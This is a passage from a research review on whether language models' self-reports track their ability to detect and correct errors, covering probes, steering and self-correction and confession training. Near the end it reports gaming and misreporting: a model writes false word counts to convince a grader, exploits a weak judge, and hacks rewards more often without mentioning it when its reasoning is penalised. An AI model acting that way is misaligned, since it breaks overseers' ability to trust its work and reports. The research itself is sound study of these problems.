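All these experiments test how accurately models report their own workings. Few studies also test whether the models that report most accurately are better at correcting their errors, and studies that measure report accuracy and error correction on the same items are hard to find.

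In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) gave seven models some fairly light extra training to report injected concepts, then tested them on 121 concepts that hadn't appeared in training. After training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9%, and named the concept correctly in 71.2% of trials. None of the trained models reported an injection when there was none.

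Rivera and Africa also asked five of the models 150 factual questions while steering them towards a particular wrong answer. If noticing a disturbance helped a model correct for it, the trained models should have given that wrong answer less often. They gave it more often:

| Model | Injections detected before training | After training | Steered into the wrong answer before training | After training |
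|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

Some of the increase has little to do with self-knowledge. Under strong steering, the untrained models often wrote gibberish, which didn't count as the wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent. The training also damaged other abilities. Gemma's score on school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, so it may simply have become a worse model. The training taught the models to report injections but didn't teach them to undo the effects.

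Even so, detecting an injection clearly didn't make the models resist it. Rivera and Africa think the models detect an injection and produce an answer by separate routes, so the detection never affects the answer. These models could report a disturbance but apparently didn't use that ability to protect their answers, which is the reverse of Agolli's dissociated agent, which uses an error signal it can't report. The result is evidence that accurate reports aren't enough for correction, but it doesn't show whether correction is possible without them.

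*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* compares models' explanations of a mistake with their performance on the same task. Three people, aged 17, 28 and 45, had written short answers to an exam question about happiness, and six models had to match each answer to its writer. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and several models usually attributed it to one of the adults. After most attempts, the experimenter revealed the right ages and asked the model to explain its choices.

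DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical of the six models. It used "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of its 114 explanations, and in the passages the author read, it was describing its own reasoning. But it was also the most confident, and it had the lowest accuracy when it saw the answers without any context, at 23%, where random matching would average 33%.

The mismatch is clear only for DeepSeek. GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate, at 25%, and mentioned stereotypes in only 2 of its 114 explanations. Claude Fable 5 got 94% right and mentioned them in 18 of 96. With three exam answers and six models, the study can't show how explanations relate to accuracy in general.

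DeepSeek's explanation may have been true, since treating formal writing as a sign of age is a kind of stereotyping. But each session started afresh, so an explanation given in one couldn't improve the next. The model's poor scores therefore don't show that the explanation was false, or that it would have been useless if the model had been able to keep it.

Another part of the experiment offers limited evidence on whether such a diagnosis would have helped. In some sessions, the models received an extra sentence telling them to consider that people may adapt their style to their readers, as a student does when writing for a teacher. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%. DeepSeek's went from 23% to 18%, which is within chance variation, so the warning didn't help DeepSeek avoid the mistake it could name afterwards.

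The warning was about how people write, so the models didn't need to know anything about their own processing to use it. To test whether self-knowledge helps, an experimenter could let each model keep its explanation of its mistake, give the model answers by new writers, and compare its accuracy with that of a model given a false explanation of the same mistake.

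## Experiments on error signals inside models

A model that gives a false account of its mistake may still contain some signal that it made one. Researchers look for such signals by planting errors in a model's reasoning, training probes on its activations, or altering the activations to see whether its answers change.

### Corrections that models don't announce

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked a reasoning model how much Janet makes a day if her ducks lay 16 eggs and she eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. They started the model's chain of thought with a passage written by GPT-5 that included the false sum 3 + 4 = 6. The model continued from there, found that 10 eggs were left, and concluded that Janet makes $20 a day. It then wrote a correct final answer, in which 3 + 4 was 7, 9 eggs were left,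 and Janet made $18, but it never mentioned that its reasoning had been wrong.

Three models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 gave the right answer after wrong reasoning on 55–78% of school mathematics problems and 41–59% of harder ones. They corrected the planted error openly in their reasoning on fewer than 6% of the school problems. A fourth model, Qwen3-4B, recovered within its reasoning much more often, on 42.7% of the school problems and 81.9% of the harder ones.

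Phan and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. The models might have memorised the answers during training, so the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the school problems with new names and numbers. The three R1 models still recovered silently on 69–72% of them. The models might instead have ignored their reasoning and solved the problem again from the question. When the researchers hid the question and left only the corrupted reasoning, the R1 models still recovered on 41–67% of the school problems.

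Phan and colleagues conclude that the models detect the error internally and correct it. Hiding the question doesn't quite show this, because the corrupted reasoning still included the facts that Janet eats three eggs and bakes with four, so a model could redo the sum without seeing the question. The final answer in the duck example does redo the sum and gets it right. A model that redoes each sum as it writes up its answer would fix the mistake without detecting it, a repair similar to the accidental ones that Li describes.

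Silent recoveries were much rarer when the researchers had not planted an error. In these runs, when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer, the final answer was right 0–11% of the time, depending on the model and the problems. For the largest R1 model on school problems, the rate was about 9%, compared with 74% with a planted error. Across all runs without a planted error, the models reached a right answer after wrong reasoning in under 2%, but that figure exaggerates the drop because most of those runs had no wrong reasoning to recover from.

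This is probably because the model can already add 3 and 4 correctly. An error in its own reasoning may come from misreading the problem, and the model will probably repeat that misreading in its final answer. Tsui found a similar gap between planted and natural errors.

#### Small errors and large ones

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) inserted errors into the reasoning of three older models. They took correct solutions that each model had written, raised one calculated number by 1 or by 101, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. Three students then read the responses.

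The students counted a recovery as open if the model pointed out the mistake, redid the calculation, or wrote the right number straight after the wrong one. They counted it as silent if the model reached the right answer and nothing in the text explained how. On school mathematics problems, the results were:

| Model | Size of error | Open recovery | Silent recovery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 50.7% | 28.4% |
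| GPT-4 | 101 | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 2.7% | 65.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 101 | 1.8% | 87.9% |
| Llama-3 70B | 1 | 2.6% | 29.2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 101 | 7.0% | 72.3% |

These rates aren't comparable with those of Phan and colleagues. The students would probably have counted the duck answer as open, because the model wrote the sum out again.

All three models recovered more often from large errors than from small ones, which is better evidence that they used an internal error signal. A model that redid every sum would correct both equally often, so something in these models must have responded to how wrong the number was. In Claude 3 Opus, that response almost never showed in the text.

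The models also responded to signs that the text was unreliable. When Yee and colleagues replaced ten letters before the error with random characters, which did not affect the arithmetic, Claude's recovery rate on school problems rose from 69.5% to 98.6%, and nearly all recoveries were silent. Repeating an error had the opposite effect. GPT-4 recovered 78.6% of the time when the wrong number appeared once, but 26.5% of the time when it appeared twice.

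However, planted errors poorly represent the mistakes models make on their own. Yee and colleagues also examined 74 of GPT-4's own faulty solutions, and only seven contained a calculation mistake that the model carried forward.

#### Right answers after bad steps

A model that reaches the right answer after a faulty step in its unedited reasoning may not have corrected that step. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) gave six models problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. They looked for right answers that depended on a plainly illogical step that the model never acknowledged. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, took such a step in 13 of its 69 correct solutions, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 2 of 172.

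In one problem, Claude had to find the powers for which a certain equation has whole-number solutions. It tried one set of numbers for the second power, found that it failed, and said that no higher power works either. The model gave no proof, but its conclusion was right, so it had no wrong conclusion to correct. It might have guessed the answer or remembered it from training data.

To make it less likely that Claude was recalling answers, the researchers tested it on the 2024 exam, which came out after its training data ended. They still confirmed 14 illogical shortcuts by hand, although they accept that some contamination remains possible. The model may therefore have been guessing, and a right answer after a bad step is weak evidence that a model silently corrected an error.

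Arcuschin and colleagues also tested whether Claude could recognize that its steps were illogical. In fresh conversations, it flagged an illogical step in all 13 faulty solutions, but also in 40 of the other 56, so this is only slight evidence that it could distinguish faulty solutions from the rest.

### A direction for finding fault

Phan and colleagues then looked for an error signal in the activations. For 1,000 school problems, they recorded a model's activations while it wrote a correct final answer, once after correct reasoning and once after a planted error. They averaged the activations for each case, subtracted the first average from the second, and called the result the critique vector. When they translated this vector into the model's vocabulary, the closest words included "Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly".

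A probe could distinguish the two sets of runs almost perfectly, but it might only have been detecting corrupted reasoning. So the researchers trained another probe only on runs with a planted error, to distinguish runs where the model recovered from runs where it didn't. On new school problems, this probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.99.

That is a better test, but the activations came from the final answer, where the model either had or hadn't written the right sum. So the probe may have detected a correction that had already happened rather than the signal that prompted it.

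Steering provides stronger evidence. On school problems with a planted error, Qwen3-4B gave the right final answer 77% of the time. Adding the critique vector to its activations raised this to nearly 90%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to just over 50%.

The vector also helped models find mistakes in solutions they hadn't written. One solution included the sum 7 + 2 + 20 = 30. The largest R1 model checked the sum and accepted it, but with the vector added, it found that the result should be 29. On ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first mistake, the vector raised the models' rate of finding that mistake by about 5 points. Steering with the model's representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect.

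Steering raised overall accuracy on ProcessBench by 1.8 to 2.5 points for all four models, although Qwen3-4B rejected slightly more correct solutions. A model could find more mistakes just by objecting to everything, but since overall accuracy rose, the vector seems to make the models better at checking as well as more critical. Because it works on solutions the models didn't write, it strengthens a general ability to find mistakes in text, which a model can also apply to its own writing.

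When Phan and colleagues used the vector on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, without planting any errors, accuracy changed by only −0.2 to +1.4 points. They suggest that a vector made from simple arithmetic slips may help little when an error comes from missing knowledge.

### A verdict before anyone asks for one

Kumaran and colleagues chose a task in which the model wrote no reasoning that it could reread. Gemma 3 27B gave short answers to 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence in each answer. It was then shown its answer again, judged whether that answer was right, and answered a second time.

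Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. It changed nearly all the wrong answers it rejected, and about a third of the new answers were right. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model always chose its most likely token, so the gain can't have come from random variation between attempts. This is intrinsic self-correction, although Gemma left most of its errors uncorrected.

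The researchers recorded the activations at the line break immediately after the answer. The request to check the answer comes later in the text, so it can't affect these activations. A probe trained on these activations predicted which wrong answers Gemma would later reject, with an AUROC of 0.96. Gemma's stated confidence scored 0.74, and the probability it had assigned to the answer's tokens was no better than chance, at 0.48. These results fit the second-order model, in which a system judges its choice using a signal partly separate from the one that produced the choice.

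The 0.96 measures how well the probe predicted which answers Gemma would call wrong, in a comparison where all the answers were wrong. It shows that the model's verdict was largely determined before anyone asked for it, and that its stated confidence reflected only part of the information behind that verdict. It doesn't show that Gemma's activations also identified the other 68% as wrong. Kumaran and colleagues cite several earlier studies with similar findings. In one of them, *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, by Hadas Orgad and colleagues, activations carried information about the quality of an answer that the model's outward confidence didn't match.

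The activations also contained a little information about whether a changed answer would be right. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and a probe predicted which of the new answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.614. The outward signals, including stated confidence and how firmly Gemma had rejected the answer, scored 0.475 when combined, no better than guessing.

An AUROC of 0.614 is too low to have much practical use, but the finding doesn't seem to be a fluke. A similar probe scored 0.77 on a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. When the researchers gave Gemma wrong answers it hadn't written, the scores were between 0.81 and 0.86.

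#### Removing the signal and putting it back

To find out whether Gemma uses this information, Kumaran and colleagues took 1,000 questions and replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which left the model almost unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. They then restored the original activations at one position and one layer at a time.

Restoring the activations at the line break in a middle layer brought back about 74% of the lost ability. A probe could also read the coming verdict from the activations at two slightly later positions, but restoring those brought back nothing. The information was present at all three positions, but these tests showed the model using it only at the line break.

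Gemma doesn't depend on the line break, however. When the researchers blanked out only the activations there, its judgments were as good as before. Blanking out the last token of the answer in the early and middle layers made its judgments much worse, and in some middle layers, blanking out the line break as well made them worse still. The two positions apparently carry the same information, so one can partly make up for the loss of the other.

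The activations at the line break may also carry some information about what the answer was. If so, restoring them would have let later layers judge the answer from scratch. The tests covered only detection, so the weak signal about which errors Gemma could fix may not have influenced its second answer.

### A signal that didn't improve the answers

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports an internal signal that predicted errors in longer reasoning well but did not help correct them. The main model, Qwen2.5-3B, solved MATH-500 problems step by step and then rated its confidence from 1 to 5. A probe on its activations distinguished wrong solutions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.95. The model's own ratings hardly differed, averaging 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

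In one example, the model had to calculate how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 litres a day. It correctly worked out 260 litres a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7. The model rated its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe gave the solution an error score of 0.93 out of 1.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the model detects errors that its text doesn't reveal. After only the first step of a solution, the probe scored 0.79, while a classifier that counted the words in that step scored 0.59. But counting words can miss errors that a reader would notice. Anyone who knows that a week has seven days can find the mistake about the cows in the text.

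They tried four ways of using the signal to get better answers from Qwen2.5-3B and the larger Qwen2.5-7B:

- **Steering.** They subtracted the probe's error direction from the activations. Accuracy rose by at most 3 points in the smaller model and 4 in the larger, and strong steering cost the smaller model 6 points.
- **Choosing the best attempt.** They generated 12 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. This gave 62% accuracy for the smaller model and 70% for the larger, compared with 75% for both when they took a majority vote.
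- **Asking for a revision.** Accuracy fell by 3 points when the models revised every solution. When they revised only the solutions that the answer key showed to be wrong, it rose by 1 point.
- **Transplanting activations.** They mixed activations from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. With an even mix, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 65% to zero.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal, meaning it can reveal an error but not correct it, but the experiments support a narrower conclusion.

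The revision experiment mainly shows that the models were bad at repairing errors. Using the answer key, a perfect error signal, to decide what to revise gained only 1 point, and no internal signal could have done better in its place. This is strong evidence that detecting errors isn't enough to correct them, but it can't show whether the models use the internal signal they have.

The probe failed to choose the best attempt for a different reason. Its AUROC of 0.95 measures how well it distinguished right from wrong solutions across different problems, so it could score highly by recognising which problems were hard. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average error scores of right and wrong solutions to the same problem differed by only 0.55 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores follow a bell curve. Such a probe might help decide which problems to pass to a stronger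 model, but it is little use for choosing among 12 attempts at one problem.

The 0.95 may also be too high because the researchers limited the reasoning to 512 tokens, so some solutions may have stopped before reaching an answer. These would count as wrong, and a probe on the last token could easily recognise them.

Subtracting the error direction makes sense only if the signal causes errors. If it helps the model notice them, subtracting it would make errors harder to notice without preventing them. A better test would be to strengthen the signal and measure whether the model checks its work more often. The transplants are even less informative about the signal, because they replaced a large part of the model's activations, and the output became incoherent.

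### Why the studies seem to disagree

Steering worked for Phan and colleagues but hardly at all for Yuan and colleagues, mostly because the errors were of different kinds. The large gains from the critique vector were on problems with a planted arithmetic mistake. Both groups also steered models on MATH-500 without planting errors, and both found little improvement. Adding the critique vector gained at most 1.4 points there, and subtracting the error direction gained at most 4.

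How well a model corrects its errors also depends on the task. When Gemma rejects a wrong answer to a trivia question, it only has to produce a different name or date, and the right one may have been its second choice. A model correcting a long calculation has to find the faulty step and redo everything that depends on it. This may be why Gemma gained 3.7 points from checking its own answers, while the models in Yuan's study gained 1 point even with an answer key.

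Model size is a less convincing explanation. Yuan and colleagues intervened only in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Gemma has 27 billion. But the critique vector had its largest effect on Qwen3-4B, the smallest model that Phan and colleagues tested. Training may matter more, since all four models in Phan's study were reasoning models. Yuan and colleagues' probe also worked on a reasoning model, with an AUROC of 0.85, but they didn't try to use the signal in that model.

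A probe may find a direction that the model doesn't use, because it learns whatever combination of activations best separates its examples. If wrong solutions tend to involve geometry, the probe may partly detect geometry, and changing how strongly the model represents geometry won't fix its mistakes. Similarly, Kumaran and colleagues found that a probe could read Gemma's verdict at positions in the text that had no effect on that verdict. So when steering along a probe's direction fails, it is evidence that the model doesn't use that direction, but the model may still use an error signal that the probe missed.

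### Recovering while the cause persists

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied a disturbance that continued throughout the reply, unlike the planted mistakes in the experiments above, which were complete before the model had to respond to them. The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards the concept of body positions at every token. The model started writing about standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a reasonable explanation of probability, apart from a stray reference to a law of optics.

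Unlike in concept injection, nobody told the model about the steering or asked whether it had noticed anything. The model reported the mistake unprompted, so this may be an example of a sense of error that a model can report.

Such recoveries were rare. The researchers adjusted the steering so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Over 4,877 trials, Llama-3.3-70B openly started again in 7.4% of its replies, and about half of these restarts improved on the first attempt, for a recovery rate of 3.8%. Four smaller models recovered in fewer than 1% of trials. In 7,892 trials without steering, no model started again.

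McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features involved in these recoveries. They compared the model's activations on answers paired with the right questions and with the wrong ones, and picked out 26 features that differed. Disabling these features cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Disabling random features that were about equally active didn't reduce either rate.

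So the model does use these features when it starts again, but most restarts happened without them. The features also aren't clearly error detectors, since only about half were more active when the model was off topic, and some appear to represent things like document formatting. Successful recoveries fell when the researchers disabled just the features that were more active off topic, and also when they disabled just the others, but each test involved about a dozen recoveries or fewer.

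#### Reading the text is enough

The restarts may not depend on the model detecting anything about its internal state. McKenzie and colleagues turned steering off and gave the same model the openings of steered, off-topic replies as the beginning of its own reply. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, depending on how much text it received, and about 95% of its restarts led to a better answer. The steered model restarted in only 2–3% of replies to the same questions, and about half of those restarts helped.

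The off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger a restart. The unsteered model had no disturbance in its activations to detect, so it must have detected from the text alone that the reply didn't answer the question. Steering made the model less likely to detect the mismatch and less able to recover.

Staying on topic after the restart is harder to explain, because the steering continues. The researchers used a different scoring method to measure the relevance of the text after the restart in 447 successful recoveries, and it averaged 54.5. When they instead gave the steered model an equally long on-topic passage to continue, its continuation averaged 30.4, and with no passage the average was 8.7. Having on-topic text to build on therefore accounts for only about half of the improvement.

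McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the act of correcting may activate other internal processes, or that the model's own correction may simply be better text to continue from. Selection alone would also produce some of the difference, because the second attempt had already succeeded in all 447 replies, whereas the continuations of the on-topic passages included failures.

#### More restarts without better repair

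When the researchers told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of replies, and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts led to an improvement with or without the instruction, so it made the model try more often without making each attempt more likely to succeed.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, had the same effect. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B and example replies that went off topic, admitted the mistake and started again, but trained the model only on the correction so that it wouldn't learn to go off topic. With more of these examples, the model started again more often when steered, but the share of restarts that helped didn't change.

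One explanation is that the model learned to write an apology without learning to recognise and fix the problem. Another is that the steering limited how good any second attempt could be. Adding "Wait" helped Tsui's models so much partly because nothing was still pushing them towards the wrong answer. McKenzie and colleagues tried only one training method, without steering the model during training, so a different method might teach it to recover, not just restart.

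### Contained, used or available

The experiments support different claims about what models do with their internal error signals:

| Study | Does the model contain an error signal? | Does it use the signal? | Can it report the signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Yes | Yes, to find mistakes in text | Not tested |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Yes | Yes, to detect its errors; not tested for repair | Partly, as stated confidence |
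| Yuan and colleagues | Yes, but it may largely reflect how hard the problem is | Not shown | Barely |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in some restarts | It announces errors, but may detect them by reading |

The evidence that models use internal error signals is strongest for detecting errors. When Kumaran and colleagues restored one small part of Gemma's activations, most of its ability to judge its answers returned. There is no comparable evidence for the repair of natural errors. The only signal that predicted successful repair was weak, and nobody has tested whether changing it changes the model's second answer.

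Of these experiments, the silent recoveries that Yee and colleagues found come closest to showing correction without a sense of error that the model can report. Claude 3 Opus corrected most of the planted mistakes and almost never mentioned them. But nobody asked it whether the wrong number looked right, and it might have been able to report the error if asked. Gemma had computed most of its verdict before it received the request to check, and it could state that verdict when asked.

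## Training runs and deployed systems

If correcting errors and reporting accurately on oneself depended on the same ability, training a model to do one should also improve the other. Developers have tried training each, but most measured only the one they were training. Two recent experiments tracked both what models did and what they wrote about it.

### Reward for right answers alone

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known case of a model learning to check its work without being shown how. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had learned only to continue text and used reinforcement learning to train it on mathematics, programming and logic problems. This produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of the reasoning model R1. During training, the model earned rewards for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers, regardless of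 what the reasoning said.

The model wrote 16 responses to each problem, and the training software scored each one against the rest:

(its reward − the average reward) / the standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose all 16 responses have the right format and four have the right answer. Counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. After normalization, each right response scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes everything in the right responses more likely, including any useful checks and any false remarks about why an earlier step went wrong.

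During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also came to use words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" five to seven times as often. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

Some of this increase may have occurred simply because responses got longer throughout training. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length at step 8,200, close to when "wait" began to spike. Accuracy and the use of reflective words rose together, but this doesn't show how much the reflection contributed to accuracy.

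Counting these words also can't show how often reflection changes an answer. In DeepSeek's best-known example, the model is partway through solving an equation when it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The algebra printed before this point is correct, and the model starts its review by squaring the same equation again. The paper leaves out some lines, which may have contained a mistake, but the printed lines show no correction. In another example, a model planning a simple dictionary program writes "Wait" at least three times and each time keeps its original plan. Similarly, Phan and colleagues tested models trained on R1's output and found that they rarely corrected planted errors openly.

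DeepSeek's training made the model much better at reaching right answers without rewarding it for describing itself accurately. The training may well have strengthened an internal error signal, since checking helps only if the model responds to what it finds.

### Training the second attempt

A few months before DeepSeek published its R1 paper, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models to revise their answers, using a method they called SCoRe (*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). They started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which got 52.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems right at first and 41.4% when asked to look again. They told the model that there might be an error, whether or not there was one.

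When training simply rewarded the second answer, the model learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it, rather than to revise. Repeating the answer earns as much reward on the training problems as real correction does. Fine-tuning on examples of corrections had a similar effect and also left models better at fixing other models' errors than their own.

SCoRe avoids this in two stages. The first rewards only the second answer, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those the original model would have given. The model therefore has to earn its reward by improving on them. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second, equal to a fixed number times the change in reward between them. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which retrained models with SCoRe for comparison with a newer method, set that number to 10. The second answer then earns:

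| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the second answer |
|---|---|---:|
| Wrong | Right | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 − 10 = −10 |

Kumar and colleagues also tested what happened when they left parts of the method out:

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| Reward for single answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
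| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |

First-answer accuracy was the same with and without the bonus, which suggests that the bonus did not encourage the model to get its first answer wrong on purpose.

Most of the improvement came from leaving right answers alone. The untrained model changed about 30% of its right answers to wrong ones, and training cut that to about 2%. The share of wrong answers fixed rose much less, from about 10% to 14.5%. Revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points after. Of that 15.6-point difference, 14.4 points came from keeping more right answers and 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. In the revision formula, SCoRe mainly raised *k*.

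The trained model's revisions also raised accuracy more than extra attempts did. With 32 responses per problem and a majority vote, accuracy rose by 7.4% when all the responses were separate attempts and by 10.5% when half of them were revisions of the other half.

In one of the paper's examples, the model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It multiplied the numbers to get 192 but gave the remainder as 1 instead of 3. In its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1, which has the same remainder when divided by 7, and got 24 and then the correct remainder, 3. It didn't say what had been wrong with the first attempt, and the reward didn't require it to. The model had learned to treat right and wrong answers differently, so it must have had some error signal, but it could have got that signal by rereading its solution.

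### Rewarding an analysis for its results

Some newer methods train models on their failures in more detail. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) took a model's failed solutions, cut them off halfway, and had the model write five new endings for each. They trained the model to produce the endings that reached the right answer, and excluded the failed first half from the training so that the model wouldn't learn to repeat it.

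On the 2025 AIME, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 30.0% to 37.5%. Training on the same number of fully correct solutions raised it to 34.7%. The 2.8-point difference is less than one problem on a 30-problem exam, but it is an average over 32 attempts at each problem. The method also did better on the other six tests. Chen and colleagues assume that the first halves usually contain errors, but they didn't require the model to identify one, so some of the new endings may have continued sound reasoning.

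Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ScRPO*, do ask for a diagnosis. Their software tells the model that its answer was wrong and prompts it to analyse the mistake and then solve the problem again. If the new answer is right, training reinforces only the analysis. This doesn't necessarily train self-knowledge, because the analysis is rewarded even if it is false, as long as the new answer is right. In the dates example, this method would have rewarded the model's false explanation, because the program that followed it passed the test.

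The training raised average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems by 6.0 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.2 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. Those gains were 2.3 and 1.4 points larger than the gains from ordinary reinforcement learning. During training, the larger model's success rate on problems it had previously got wrong rose from 15.2% to a peak of 31.9%, but it had outside feedback that its first answers to those problems were wrong.

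*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) measures more directly what explanations add. It trained seven models to flag a wrong step and replace it, using training examples with and without GPT-4o's explanation of why the step was wrong. Training raised average accuracy on competition mathematics by 1.11 points without the explanations and 1.36 points with them. On school mathematics, the gains were 0.69 and 0.87 points. The explanations therefore added at most 0.25 points, and they were about the mathematics rather than the model's processing.

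Flagging more errors didn't guarantee better answers. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 49.9% and 54.6% of its wrong steps after training with two earlier methods, compared with 35.9% after the new method with explanations. But the models trained with the earlier methods scored 48.5% and 48.7% on competition mathematics, below the new method's 51.7% and the untrained model's 50.4%. The methods also differ in other ways, but a model that flags too many steps can easily spoil sound reasoning.

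In one of the paper's examples, a false diagnosis did no lasting harm. A custodian has five eight-hour days to clean 80 classrooms, at 15 minutes each, and the model must work out what percentage of each day this takes. Both the untrained and the trained model calculated 250% and noticed that this was impossible. The untrained model kept repeating the calculation. The trained one twice blamed the wrong step, saying that it shouldn't have multiplied by 100. It then realised that it had counted the hours in one day instead of five, and got the right answer of 50%. It kept looking after two wrong explanations because 250% was impossible, and it might not have done so if its wrong answer had been a plausible one, such as 60%.

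### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried the reverse, training a model to report its failings without training it to correct them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a second output, called a confession, after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a failing doesn't lower that reward.

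In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a supposed word count after each sentence, apparently to convince the grader. The first sentence was labelled as 12 words but had only 11. In its confession, the model wrote that it hadn't met the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions. If the model had broken its instructions half the time, for example, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations. It would still have been much more candid than many of the chains of thought in the hint experiments.

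Most confessions of this kind don't require much introspection. Anyone can count the words in a sentence, and a model can check its letter against the instructions by rereading both. A confession that the model was trying to fool the grader gives more information about the model itself, but it still doesn't describe how the model's activations produced the answer. OpenAI found that confessions worked even when the model had written no chain of thought before its answer, so the model doesn't need to reread its reasoning to confess.

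#### Better reports and worse behaviour

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The main model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its answers' scores rose with the weak judge but fell with a stronger one. Similarly, when DeepSeek trained a model using another model's ratings of helpfulness, the ratings rose while the trained model's performance on programming problems fell.

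The confessions became more accurate over the same period, even though the weak judge was just as easy to fool about them. By the end, the model confessed nearly every time it had broken its instructions. OpenAI thinks that admitting a failing was easier than inventing a convincing false account. The company acknowledges that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it."

The experiment shows that a model's reports can become more accurate while its behaviour gets worse, but not that accurate reports are useless for correction. The researchers deliberately separated the two rewards, and the model wrote its confession after finishing its answer. A fairer test would give the confession back to the model and let it revise. In the letter example, the confession identified an unmet requirement, which is a good start on fixing the error.

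Almost all of the failings that the model didn't confess were cases where the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Training for honesty got the model to report errors it had already detected, but it can't report errors it hasn't noticed, which are also the ones it most needs help to correct.

Training a model to admit one kind of failing can make it more likely to admit others. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also became more likely to admit to hidden objectives. In the paper's own method, an add-on to the model writes the honest report, and the software switches the add-on off while the model writes its main answer. Training the add-on therefore can't change the model's answers. Even if the reports became perfect, the model would keep making the same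 mistakes unless someone used the reports to fix them.

### Penalising what a model writes

Training can also make a model's reports less complete. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. Google did not use the run for any released model.

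Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

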